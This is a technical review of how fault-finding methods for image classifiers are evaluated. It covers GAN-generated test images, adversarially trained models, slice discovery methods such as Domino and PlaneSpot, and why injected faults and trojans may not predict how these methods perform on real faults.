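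An early version of the 2020 paper describes a single labeller, who did not know the purpose of the work. In the final version, five people judged the pictures and the majority decided. In the interface shown in the early version, the labeller first saw the seed and chose whether it showed the intended class, something else, something unclear or nothing meaningful. Only after accepting the seed did the labeller see the altered picture, next to the original, and answer the same question again. This procedure may make label preservation look somewhat better than it is, because someone who has just agreed that a picture shows a palace may be inclined to agree again about a slightly different version.

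According to the 2021 paper, people judged that about 80% of the altered images kept their label. Dunn and colleagues considered this enough to reveal faults, and added that limiting the change more tightly would raise the share but require more computation.

The seeds, which were unaltered BigGAN images, were a bigger problem. In the final version of the 2020 experiments, the judges rejected 53 of about 192 seeds, or 28%, although a classifier had already accepted them. Some of these rejections may be too strict, since ImageNet contains many classes that people don't know well. In the early version, the labels the human judge rejected included "velvet" and "spotted salamander". Still, the rejection rate is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's statement that the earlier experiments confirm that BigGAN consistently generates the requested class.

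In 2020 Dunn and colleagues excluded the rejected seeds from their results. In 2021 their only check on a seed was the tested classifier's answer, and they report no human screening. The 28% of seeds rejected in the earlier experiments had passed that same kind of check. If both rates carried over, only 72% × 80%, or about 58%, of the 2021 test images would show the intended class. This problem affects the injected-fault experiment less, because the experimenters looked at every picture. For EfficientNet, the 200 failing cases counted per pair could include more than 80 unfair ones, even where the two classes don't overlap.

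The rates may not carry over exactly. The 80% comes from searches that could alter all the layers, whereas the 2021 experiments altered only the first six. In the 2020 measurements, EfficientNet needed an average change of 36 when all layers were available and 97 when only the first six were. These numbers are not strictly comparable, but early layers tend to affect the picture more, so the change of 97 was probably much more visible. On the other hand, the 2020 targets were random, and it should take a smaller change to make a classifier confuse a palace with a castle than a volcano with a goldfish. It also takes a smaller change to turn a palace into something that people would call a castle.

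The method has had one independent check. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, used it to generate 20 failing cases for VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, all from seed images of pizza. Two paid workers assessed each image and judged that all 20 still showed pizza. With only 20 images, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as 14%, and the test covered one very recognisable class. The method did far worse on digits. Among the valid images on which both workers agreed, only 54% of the handwritten digits and 46% of the photographed house numbers kept their label. A small change of shape can turn one digit into another, and it may also turn a palace into a castle more easily than it turns a pizza into something else.

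Better generators should reduce the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) found that diffusion models produce more valid failing cases on ImageNet than GANs do.

Dunn and colleagues think the pictures only have to be recognisable, not realistic. If a classifier recognises an unrealistic palace and then calls it a castle because clouds have appeared, it has still used the clouds. This seems right, as long as someone has checked that people, and not just the classifier, can recognise the palace.

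### Whether 200 failing cases amount to a fault

Dunn and colleagues explain why EfficientNet has no nameable fault by distinguishing two kinds of feature. An intelligible feature matches a concept that people use, such as the cloudiness of a sky or whether a screen is on. An unintelligible feature is one that a network can compute but people have no concept for. Their examples include the green value of the 63,099th pixel and the largest result of some filter over a region of the image.

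They then argue that classifiers should be expected to use mostly unintelligible features. A network that has to tell lions from sunflowers doesn't need the concept of a leg. Legs are often hidden or outside the picture, whereas fur is visible whenever a lion is, so a fur detector is more useful. It would be surprising if the features that best separate two classes in the training data were the ones people happen to have words for. They also point to research showing that ImageNet networks often rely on texture more than shape, and to the fact that tiny pixel changes can fool them. They conclude that a tester who looks only for intelligible faults will miss many others.

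The conclusion is plausible, and the networks' sensitivity to invisible pixel changes is strong evidence that they use some features people can't see. The lion example is weaker evidence than it seems, because fur is a feature people can understand. The example shows that a network may rely on a different feature from the one a person would choose, but a tester could still find and name that feature.

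Dunn and colleagues also infer that EfficientNet's failing cases are due to unintelligible features, because no simple pattern was visible. By this reasoning, any set of failures would reveal a fault, whether intelligible or unintelligible. But failures without a visible pattern have other possible explanations. The 200 cases might come from dozens of unrelated weaknesses. Many of the pictures might have changed class or never shown it properly. Everybody might also have overlooked a nameable feature, since the search alters several things at once. The first experiment makes this last possibility quite likely, because some of the injected faults were visible in only 9% to 16% of the pictures, even to people who knew exactly what to look for. An equally faint natural fault would have gone unnoticed in EfficientNet's failing cases, however intelligible it was.

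A tester can check whether failures share a cause without being able to name it. One way is to take half of the palaces that EfficientNet classifies as castles, average the changes p that produced them, and add this average to the activations of new palace seeds. If EfficientNet then classifies most of the new pictures as castles while people still see palaces, the failures have something in common. Another way is to retrain the network on half of the failing cases, with the correct labels, and see whether it classifies the other half correctly. The retraining test fits a criterion from elsewhere in the paper, where Dunn and colleagues treat two sets of failures as signs of the same fault if the same fix would remove both. They report neither test on EfficientNet's failures.

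So the second experiment found failing cases but did not identify a fault. The cases still have some value, because even if only 58% of them are fair, a pair such as palace and castle has over a hundred real errors, and pixel-level testing would not have produced these images. But a developer given these images would not know what to change, or whether similar errors would occur on ordinary photographs.

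### Whether these faults differ from pixel-level ones

Dunn and colleagues claim that their method finds faults that existing methods can't. They first measured how far 1,000 altered images were from their seeds. Every image exceeded the usual limits for pixel-level tests, and in many, at least one colour value had changed from one end of its range to the other. A pixel-level method with those limits could not have produced the same pictures, but Dunn and colleagues note that two different pictures can still reveal the same fault.

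The researchers used adversarially trained classifiers to test whether the failures found by the GAN method come from sensitivity to small pixel changes. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image by the small pixel change that currently misleads the network most, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. This makes the network much less sensitive to such changes. If that sensitivity also caused the failures found by the GAN method, an adversarially trained network should handle those cases too.

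Both adversarially trained classifiers were ResNet50 networks, one trained against changes limited in ℓ2 distance and the other against changes limited to 4/255 in ℓ∞ distance. For the first, the 2020 paper gives a limit of 0.3 and the 2021 paper a limit of 3. The correct value is 3, because the accuracies that the 2020 paper lists for this model, 57.90% normally and 35.16% under attack, are the ones that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) published in *Robustness (Python Library)* for the model trained with that limit. An ordinary ResNet50 drops from 76.13% to 0.13% under an attack of that size, so the training greatly improves accuracy under attack but considerably lowers normal accuracy.

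Dunn and colleagues generated failing cases for EfficientNet-B4 and for an ordinary ResNet50, with both methods, and gave them to the adversarially trained models. These are the shares that the models got right:

| Failing cases made for | What was altered | ℓ2-trained model | ℓ∞-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixels | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Generator activations | 27% | 24% |
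| ResNet50 | Pixels | 36% | 32% |
| ResNet50 | Generator activations | 25% | 22% |

The rest of the cases transferred. For EfficientNet, these made up 44% and 47% of the pixel-level cases and 73% and 76% of the GAN cases. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two methods detect different kinds of fault.

The two models' accuracy on ordinary photographs is 57.90% and 55.45%. They do almost as well on EfficientNet's pixel-level failures, but score about 31 points below normal on the GAN cases. This supports the conclusion, though unfair test images could account for part of the gap. For a pessimistic estimate, suppose that 58% of the GAN pictures show the intended class, and that the ℓ2-trained model gets its normal 58% of those right and never gives the intended class for the rest. It would then score 34% without any special weakness to the changes, and its actual score was 27%. If the pixel-level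 tests started from the same BigGAN seeds, bad seeds would have lowered both scores, and only the 20% of labels lost during the search would count against the GAN cases. That would explain a drop from 56% to about 45%, which is still far above 27%. The comparison doesn't include the two models' accuracy on the unaltered seeds, which would settle much of this.

The results for ResNet50 are less clear. The gap between the two methods is only 10 or 11 points, and the pixel-level failures also transfer well. Dunn and colleagues attribute this to the shared network design. But 36% is hardly more than the 35.16% that the ℓ2-trained model gets when attacked directly, and changes made for another network normally do less damage than a direct attack. Perhaps the pixel changes exceeded the limit used in the model's training, or the starting images were harder than the validation photographs.

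High transfer shows that both networks get the picture wrong, but it doesn't show that they share a fault. Besides removing one fault, adversarial training changes which features a network relies on, so the new network may fail on an altered palace for a different reason.

The 2020 paper has better evidence, because there Dunn and colleagues searched each classifier directly and left out every picture whose label people rejected. They measured the average size of the change needed to produce the target answer, so a larger number means a classifier that is harder to fool:

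| Classifier | First six layers altered | Last six layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet50 | 89 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50, ℓ2-trained | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet50, ℓ∞-trained | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training made ResNet50 much harder to fool through the last six layers, which control fine detail, but much easier to fool through the first six, which control shape and layout. The adversarially trained models' low normal accuracy can't explain this, because it should have made them easier to fool through either set of layers. Sensitivity to fine detail and to layout therefore seem to be separate weaknesses, and reducing one can make the other worse. Dunn and colleagues suspect that a network that can no longer rely on texture picks up accidental patterns among larger features instead. Dunn's doctoral thesis, *Testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning*,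 presents this trade-off as its main empirical finding.

The same table suggests that the EfficientNet experiment may have searched the part of the generator where the classifier has the fewest faults. EfficientNet was hardest to fool through changes in the first six layers, which Dunn and colleagues searched because people can interpret the changes there. This is the result to expect if ordinary classifiers rely mainly on texture and other fine detail, because the later layers control that detail.

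## Why finding injected faults does not show that a method finds real ones

Dunn and colleagues could name the cause of their failing cases only in classifiers where they had injected the faults themselves. Other researchers have since injected hundreds of faults to test slice discovery methods, which sort existing labelled images into groups instead of generating new ones. Some of these groups should be slices on which a trained classifier does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name, which found the injected slice in 36% of 1,235 test settings.

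The experiments don't show whether Domino would find about a third of the faults in an ordinary classifier or a smaller share.

### How Domino works

Domino first computes an embedding of each image with CLIP or a similar model. It then fits a mixture model, which describes the images as a blend of overlapping clusters. Each cluster Sⱼ has a typical position and spread among the embeddings, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of the classifier's predictions. For image i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the label and ŷᵢ the prediction. The program looks for the clusters that make this sum as large as possible:

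Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

The exponent γ sets how much weight the clustering gives to labels and predictions relative to image content. If γ is low, the clusters contain similar images, which the classifier may get right. If γ is high, each cluster tends to contain one type of error, but the images may have little in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. Their program fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the labels.

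Finally, Domino tries to name each cluster. It averages the embeddings of the cluster's images, subtracts the average embedding for the cluster's most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For ImageNet, the candidate phrases are "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For a cluster of school buses in snow, subtracting the average school bus embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "a photo of snow".

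### How experimenters inject a slice

To inject a slice, Eyuboglu and colleagues selected or relabelled images from an existing dataset and trained a new classifier on them. They did this in three ways:

- For a rare slice, they made one kind of image scarce within its class. A classifier that detects vehicles might see very few ambulances, for example.
- For a correlation slice, they made the label go together with an unrelated attribute. The slice consists of the images that break this pattern.
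- For a noisy label slice, they gave wrong labels to some of the images of one kind.

A number α sets the strength of the injection. In a rare slice, α is the slice's share of its class, from 1% to 10%. In a noisy label slice, it is the share of wrong labels, from 1% to 30%. In a correlation slice, it is the correlation coefficient between label and attribute, from 0.2 to 0.8. If half the images have the label and half have the attribute, the label and attribute match in (1 + α)/2 of the images, or between 60% and 90%.

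Most of the settings use ImageNet or CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes such as hair colour. The rest use chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Eyuboglu and colleagues accepted a trained classifier only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the injected slice than elsewhere.

They scored the methods by precision-at-k, with k = 10. Each method ranks the images in a group by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is

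precision-at-10 = (number of the top 10 images that belong to the injected slice) / 10.

A method returns several groups, and it succeeds if the group that best matches the injected slice has a precision above a set threshold. This score does not measure how much of the slice the method recovered. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives a reason researchers mostly avoid measuring that. A method may split one slice into two groups or merge two slices into one group, so the result depends on how researchers match groups to slices.

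### What Domino found

Domino found the injected slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Domino was also surprisingly good at naming slices. In the settings with ordinary photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy label slices.

On correlation slices, however, a much simpler method did better. It only groups the images by correct and predicted label, without analyzing the images themselves. Most of the benchmark's classifiers are binary, so this gives four groups, two of which contain the errors.

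Suppose, for example, that a classifier detects birds, and that a quarter of the pictures without birds show sky. The classifier mistakes 40% of those for birds, but only 5% of the other birdless pictures. Then 10% of all birdless pictures are errors with sky and 3.75% are errors without it, so sky appears in 73% of these errors. A program that picked ten of these errors at random would have an average precision of 0.73 without detecting sky. A good score on a correlation slice therefore doesn't show that a method has found what the errors have in common.

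### The same procedure in 2026

Researchers still test new methods this way. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use radiology reports and image metadata along with chest X-rays. They injected the same three types of slice. In the first experiment, they selected training images so that medical devices such as tubes appeared mostly in patients without a collapsed lung, with a correlation of 0.7. In the second, only 2% of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart were taken from the side. In the third, they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal X-rays. They trained 100 classifiers for each experiment, required an accuracy gap of at least 10%, and scored the groups by precision-at-10.

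*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also supports its method largely by showing that it recovers well-known biases. Not all known biases are injected, but testing on them has the same limitation, because the experimenters know what the method should find before the search starts.

When we use a method's success rate on injected faults to estimate its success rate on real ones, we assume that the injected faults are a fair sample of the real ones. The two groups would have to be alike in everything that affects how easily a method finds a fault, but they differ in at least five ways.

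### Injected faults have names

To inject a fault, experimenters usually select images by a feature that somebody has already labelled. Every slice in the Domino benchmark corresponds to a known class or attribute, so Domino's 36% is a success rate on faults that people can name. Dunn and colleagues expect most ordinary faults to depend on features that people have no word for.

Choosing nameable faults may also favour some methods over others. CLIP learned from captions, so its embeddings separate pictures by the things people write about. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with the trained classifier's own activations, mean precision fell by nearly 15 points. But a feature that only the classifier uses must appear in its activations and may be missing from CLIP's embeddings. Consistent with this, the activations came much closer to matching CLIP on correlation slices,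 where the classifier does use the injected attribute. A benchmark of nameable faults may therefore lead users to choose the wrong embedding for finding faults without a name.

The X-ray experiments show a similar effect. On the rare slice, Liu and colleagues' method scored 0.91 with metadata alone and 0.62 with images alone. As they point out, this is because the metadata include the injected feature, which was whether an X-ray was taken from the front or the side. The result supports using metadata to find faults that depend on information in the metadata, but it gives no reason to expect the same advantage for other faults.

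### The experimenter knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They studied explanation methods, which are meant to show what a classifier's predictions depend on. Some produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. The classifiers identified dog breeds, or assessed bone age or knee arthritis from X-rays. The researchers altered the training images of one class by adding a text tag, adding stripes or blurring the background, so that the classifier learned to use this signal.

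The heat maps highlighted the tag when the tester knew about it and chose images that contained it. A tester who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the biased classifier's heat maps for such images with those of a normal classifier. For bone age, the similarity between the two classifiers' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the other. The researchers concluded that the maps do not reveal the problem. By their own rule of thumb, however, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the maps from those three methods did change. A tester would have difficulty noticing this, because they usually have no normal classifier for comparison.

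The heat maps also highlighted the tag for normal classifiers, which did not rely on it. On pictures of dogs with the tag, these classifiers' maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The range for the biased classifiers was 0.71 to 0.88, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that a classifier used it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants without the warning gave the biased classifiers a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations raised some doubt, but people did not reject the classifiers. Among participants with the warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept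 the user specifies, and stayed at 3 for the other two methods.

For these explanation methods, success with a known signal doesn't carry over to an unknown one. This is good evidence against judging a method only by tests in which the tester knows the answer, though the study didn't cover programs that search for failures. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious signals after all, and proposes a different way to measure this.

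In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) injected faults into an ImageNet classifier and asked people to identify them from synthetic pictures. Each fault was a trojan, which makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer in response to a chosen trigger. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to respond to twelve triggers. Four were small patches, such as a smiley that makes the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were real objects, such as a fork that makes it answer "cicada".

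Nine methods generated or assembled pictures meant to produce each wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten best pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods. No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none worked in general for the style triggers.

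These participants had far more help than a tester looking for unknown faults. They knew there was a trigger, and it was always among the eight options. The methods were also given the wrong answer they had to produce, whereas a tester would have to guess which of the 1,000 classes to investigate. Even a perfect score would only have shown that people can recognise a fault when it is among the options they are shown.

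Knowing the answer can also raise scores when no people are involved. Liu and colleagues let their method return up to five groups and reported the one with the highest precision-at-10. A tester who doesn't know the answer can't make that choice. In the main tests, 20% of the test images belonged to the injected slice, so ten images picked at random would score 0.20 on average, but the best of five random groups would average about 0.35. With metadata alone, their method scored 0.36 on the noisy label slice, and more than half of those runs produced no valid slice.

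A group of errors is also easier to interpret when you already know which fault was injected. In the experiment with wrong labels on frontal X-rays, the word that best distinguished the errors was "portable". Liu and colleagues counted this as a success, because X-rays from portable machines are frontal. Someone who didn't know about the injection might reasonably have blamed the machines, or the condition of patients too ill to leave their beds.

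### Real faults count as false alarms

A classifier with an injected fault also has ordinary faults, because it was also trained on real photographs. Nobody has listed those ordinary faults, so a method gets no credit for finding them.

Suppose a classifier has one injected fault and nine ordinary ones, and two methods each report five groups of images. Method A finds five of the ordinary faults, while Method B finds the injected fault and reports four groups of unrelated images.

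| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults found | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Apparent false alarms | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Faults actually found | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Actual false alarms | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

B looks better against the list on both measures, although A found five times as many faults and reported nothing false. B would also score higher on precision-at-10, which uses only the best-matching group and so would not penalize B for its four useless groups.

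Yu, Zou and colleagues (*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2025) found a likely example in a classifier they trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Among people without blond hair, their method picked out photographs of women in a vintage style, on which the classifier's accuracy was 75.7% instead of the usual 98.2%. CelebA has no label for vintage style, so this finding could not have been counted as correct in a benchmark built from its attributes.

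Eyuboglu and colleagues knew about the problem and added tests on simulated classifiers, which assign predictions at random with fixed error rates and never process an image. For photographs, a simulated classifier is right on 40% of the images in the slice and 75% of the others. Its errors outside the slice are random, so there should be no other faults to find. Domino often scored higher on simulated classifiers than on trained ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues think this is partly because trained classifiers have unlisted faults and partly because trained classifiers are likely to have smaller accuracy gaps. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

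In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues went further and generated all their images from simple shapes. Their classifiers only had to detect whether an image contained a square. Because the researchers controlled every feature that could vary, they could check that a classifier had exactly the faults they intended. This gave them a complete list of faults, which they needed to measure how many a method missed and how many of its reports were false. However, a method might do well on drawings of squares and circles and badly on photographs. The researchers found that the main trends held in further experiments with 100,000 photographs, but they had no complete list of faults for those experiments.

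### Training may install a different fault

Dunn and colleagues suspected that some of their classifiers had learned a different feature from the intended one. Requiring an accuracy gap doesn't rule this out. A vehicle detector may do badly on ambulances because they were rare in training, or because most of the few examples were photographed at night. In the second case, a method that reported "vehicles at night" would be right about the cause but might still receive a low score.

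Yu and colleagues found a more basic problem in the 886 publicly available settings of the Domino benchmark. Many of them list more than one slice on which the classifier is supposed to do badly, but on some of those slices it does better than it does overall. A method that correctly leaves out such a slice would be marked as missing a fault. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues used only the worst slice in each setting. They don't say how many of these mislabelled slices there are or how they got into the benchmark, so it's unclear how much they affected Domino's original score.

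Experimenters can reduce the problem by testing whether the classifier has learned to rely on the injected signal. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag, stripes or blur to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, and measured how often its answer changed to the class associated with that signal. They called a classifier biased only if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal only if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. This test shows that adding the signal changes the answer, which an accuracy gap alone does not show.

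Plumb and colleagues found that mislabelling images was the most reliable way to inject the faults they wanted. Their classifiers were about 99% accurate on images outside the faulty groups and almost always wrong on images inside them. Few real faults are likely to be this extreme, so injected faults that are easy to verify may also be unusually easy to find.

### Test classifiers differ from strong pretrained ones

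For the photographs and X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small network, from scratch for at most ten passes through the training images. Liu and colleagues also used ResNet-18, with only 1,000 training images per classifier. EVA-02, by contrast, learned from far more images than ImageNet contains and chooses among 1,000 classes.

Additional training data probably changes which faults a classifier has. A small classifier that has seen few ambulances may fail on ambulances in general, but a network that has seen a great many photographs from other sources probably has no trouble with them. Its remaining faults may involve rarer combinations of features or smaller accuracy gaps. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that slices are hard to discover when α, the strength of the injected fault, is low, so a method's success on strong injected faults is little evidence that it can find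 weak ones.

Casper and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing a standard ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 points. But networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly. The patches caused the intended wrong answer in 92% to 98% of the validation images they were added to, and the styles in 82% to 100%. The real objects caused it only 31% to 43% of the time, which is probably closer to how ordinary faults behave.

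### Success on one benchmark may not carry over to another

A method's success rate on injected faults is unlikely to predict its performance on real ones if its ranking changes from one benchmark to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that rankings often change in this way among benchmarks for mitigation methods, which try to stop a classifier from relying on spurious features. The best method on Waterbirds, which tests whether classifiers judge birds by their background, was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across methods, scores on the two were negatively correlated.

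Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a good benchmark: ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy between groups of images, different methods should get different scores, and similar benchmarks should agree. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, met none. With ordinary training, the accuracies of its groups had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, so the methods had little to fix.

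One recommendation is to choose the benchmark most similar to one's own data. The proposed measure of similarity compares ordinary training with training that gives more weight to small groups, which requires group labels. A tester looking for unknown faults doesn't have these labels and so can't tell which benchmark is most similar.

These results are about fixing faults, so they only suggest that discovery benchmarks might disagree too. There is some direct evidence that they do. Plumb and colleagues also introduced a method called PlaneSpot, and in their experiments it matched or beat existing methods in many cases. Yu and colleagues then ran it on the public Domino settings along with their own method, MCSD, and Spotlight, an older one. These are the mean precision-at-10 scores:

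| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

PlaneSpot came last on all three types of slice. The two evaluations differ in their images, faults and scoring, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Still, a tester could easily choose a different method depending on which evaluation they read.

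### What injected faults are good for

Researchers have a strong reason to keep injecting faults. They can't measure how many faults a method misses without knowing how many there are, and nobody knows that for an ordinary classifier.

Injection also allows controlled comparisons. When Liu and colleagues raised the injected slice's share of the test images from 20% to 30% in the noisy label experiment, precision improved for every combination of images, reports and metadata. Part of this rise is automatic, because random groups would also contain more images from the slice. But the experiment can still help explain why a method failed, which is much harder to learn when the classifier's faults are unknown.

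A method's failure to find injected faults can be more informative than its success. Casper and colleagues think trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because networks learn them so strongly. If so, a method that can't reveal a trojan, even with eight options to choose from, will probably not reveal subtler faults of the same kind.

This argument works only if the fault is really in the classifier and is of a kind the method was designed to find. For example, TABOR, one of the methods Casper and colleagues tested, was developed for triggers confined to one part of the picture, such as patches. Its failure on patches counts against it, but styles can change the whole picture, so failing on those is little evidence of how well it does its intended job. Casper and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their twelve trojans should count against a method.

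In some of the 64% of settings where Domino did not find the injected slice, it may have found a real fault that wasn't on the list, or correctly ignored a slice on which the classifier did well. The score may therefore underestimate Domino in some respects and overestimate it in others, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

It is reasonable to concentrate on faults that testers can name, because developers can only collect more pictures of something they can describe, although they can retrain on the failing images without naming the fault. But even a nameable fault in a strong classifier may be weaker than the injected ones, and the tester has to recognise it without being told what it is. To learn whether a method can find such faults, researchers have to run it on a classifier with no injected faults and then test each suspected fault on images that weren't used in the search.

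## Grouping real errors, and checking whether the groups hold up

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tried two slice discovery methods on a model without injected faults. Fifteen people looked at groups of images on which the model did badly and described where they thought it failed. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on images that fitted each description. About half of the descriptions were right.

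Most earlier evaluations did not include this check. It matters because the failure rate inside such a group is usually higher than the model's failure rate on that kind of image overall.

### Why a group of errors looks worse than it is

Suppose a test set contains 200 photographs of giraffes with people, and a model misses the giraffe in 20 of them, or 10%. It also misses 10% of giraffes without people, so the people make no difference. A slice discovery method looks for groups of similar images with many errors, and it might return 20 of the 200 photographs, including 16 of the failures. Anyone looking at this group will see giraffes with people and a failure rate of 80%. If a tester then collects 50 new photographs of giraffes with people, the model will fail on about five, or 10%.

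The inflation arises because the method picked these photographs partly for being failures, so they don't represent the other 180. In an extreme case described by Plumb and colleagues, a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, but a method returns only the 10% it gets wrong, so the model's accuracy on such pictures appears to be zero.

Chance can inflate the failure rate even if a method ignores errors when it forms the groups. Suppose a tester sorts photographs by content into 40 groups of 20, and the model's true failure rate is 20% on every group. Each group should contain four failures on average, but some will contain more by luck. The probability that a particular group has eight or more is 3.2%, so the probability that at least one of the 40 does is

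1 − (1 − 0.032)^40 ≈ 73%.

A tester who reports the worst group will therefore usually report a failure rate of 40% or more, but the model should fail on only about four of 20 new photographs of the same kind, or 20%.

New images correct both problems, as long as the tester chooses them without looking at the model's answers.

### How PlaneSpot forms its groups

The two methods in the study were Domino and PlaneSpot, the method from Plumb and colleagues. PlaneSpot works on one class at a time:

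1. It records the activations of the tested model's last hidden layer for every image of the class, along with the model's confidence in that class.
2. A program called scvis reduces each list of activations to two coordinates, like a position on a map. It tries to keep images close together on the map if their activations were similar. PlaneSpot then rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1.
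3. It adds a third number to each position, the model's confidence multiplied by a weight w.
4. It fits a mixture model to these points, as Domino does to its embeddings. A standard statistical criterion sets the number of clusters by rewarding a close fit and penalising every extra cluster.
5. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

The ranking favours large groups. A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, while a cluster of 10 images with 8 errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, even though the smaller cluster's error rate is twice as high.

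Plumb and colleagues reduced the activations to two coordinates because clustering is generally easier in few dimensions. In their tests with injected faults, PlaneSpot found 88% of the faults in models trained on drawings of simple shapes, but only 48% in models trained on photographs, even with a more lenient definition of success. Every method they tested found a smaller share of the faults when a model had several, often because it merged two faults into one group. This could be a serious problem in ordinary classifiers, which probably have many faults.

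They also looked at PlaneSpot's maps for models with faults that earlier researchers had documented. Several of these faults appeared as separate clusters, but many of the clusters were so small or oddly shaped that an ordinary clustering program would probably miss them, though a person looking at the map might spot them.

### From 60 groups to 180 descriptions

Johnson and colleagues used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes containing 91 kinds of object. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on 15% of the photographs to identify the objects in each one, and did nothing to bias the photographs or the training. They kept 75% for testing, which gave the slice discovery methods plenty of errors to group.

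The study covered five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The model detected 83% of the giraffes but only 58% of the broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied their top four groups for every object. For comparison, the researchers made four more groups per object by picking the model's errors at random, which is what developers see if they scroll through the mistakes. There were 60 groups in total.

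The participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each method and four of random errors, without knowing which was which. They first saw 40 random pictures of the object and the model's overall accuracy on that object. They then saw 20 pictures from a group, with a red border around each error. Participants wrote down one kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly, marked the pictures that fitted, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people described each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

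In an early trial, participants could write whatever they liked and often combined two ideas, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal. In the main study, the researchers asked for a single idea, because slice discovery methods are meant to return one fault per group.

### How many descriptions were right

The researchers judged each description by the gap

accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on the images that fit the description,

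and counted it as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points.

Comparing every test image with 180 descriptions would have taken too long, so CLIP ranked the images of the object in each description by how well they matched it. The researchers inspected the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing which method had produced the group or how often the model was wrong on those images. They found at least 15 fitting images for 136 of the descriptions and left out the rest.

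CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are easier for the model. It detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures that best matched "a photo of broccoli", compared with 58% of all broccoli pictures. For the main result, the researchers therefore replaced the accuracy on all images of the object with the accuracy on 100 pictures that CLIP had picked in this way. They also tried two other versions of the check. One used all images of the object for comparison. The other did the same, but ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone. These are the shares of descriptions that counted as correct:

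| How the researchers checked | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against 100 pictures picked by CLIP | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Against all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Against all images, with the other ranking | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino came first every time, and its lead over random errors was statistically significant in all three versions, unlike PlaneSpot's. The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers collected the images, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than any particular success rate. Domino may also have had a slight advantage because it forms its groups with CLIP, which the researchers also used to find the images for the check.

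Surprisingly, people were right about a third of the time after looking at random errors. Perhaps 20 errors are enough to notice a common weakness, such as partly hidden objects. Or many of the kinds of picture people think of may be at least 20 points harder than average. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed participants who guessed without seeing any errors.

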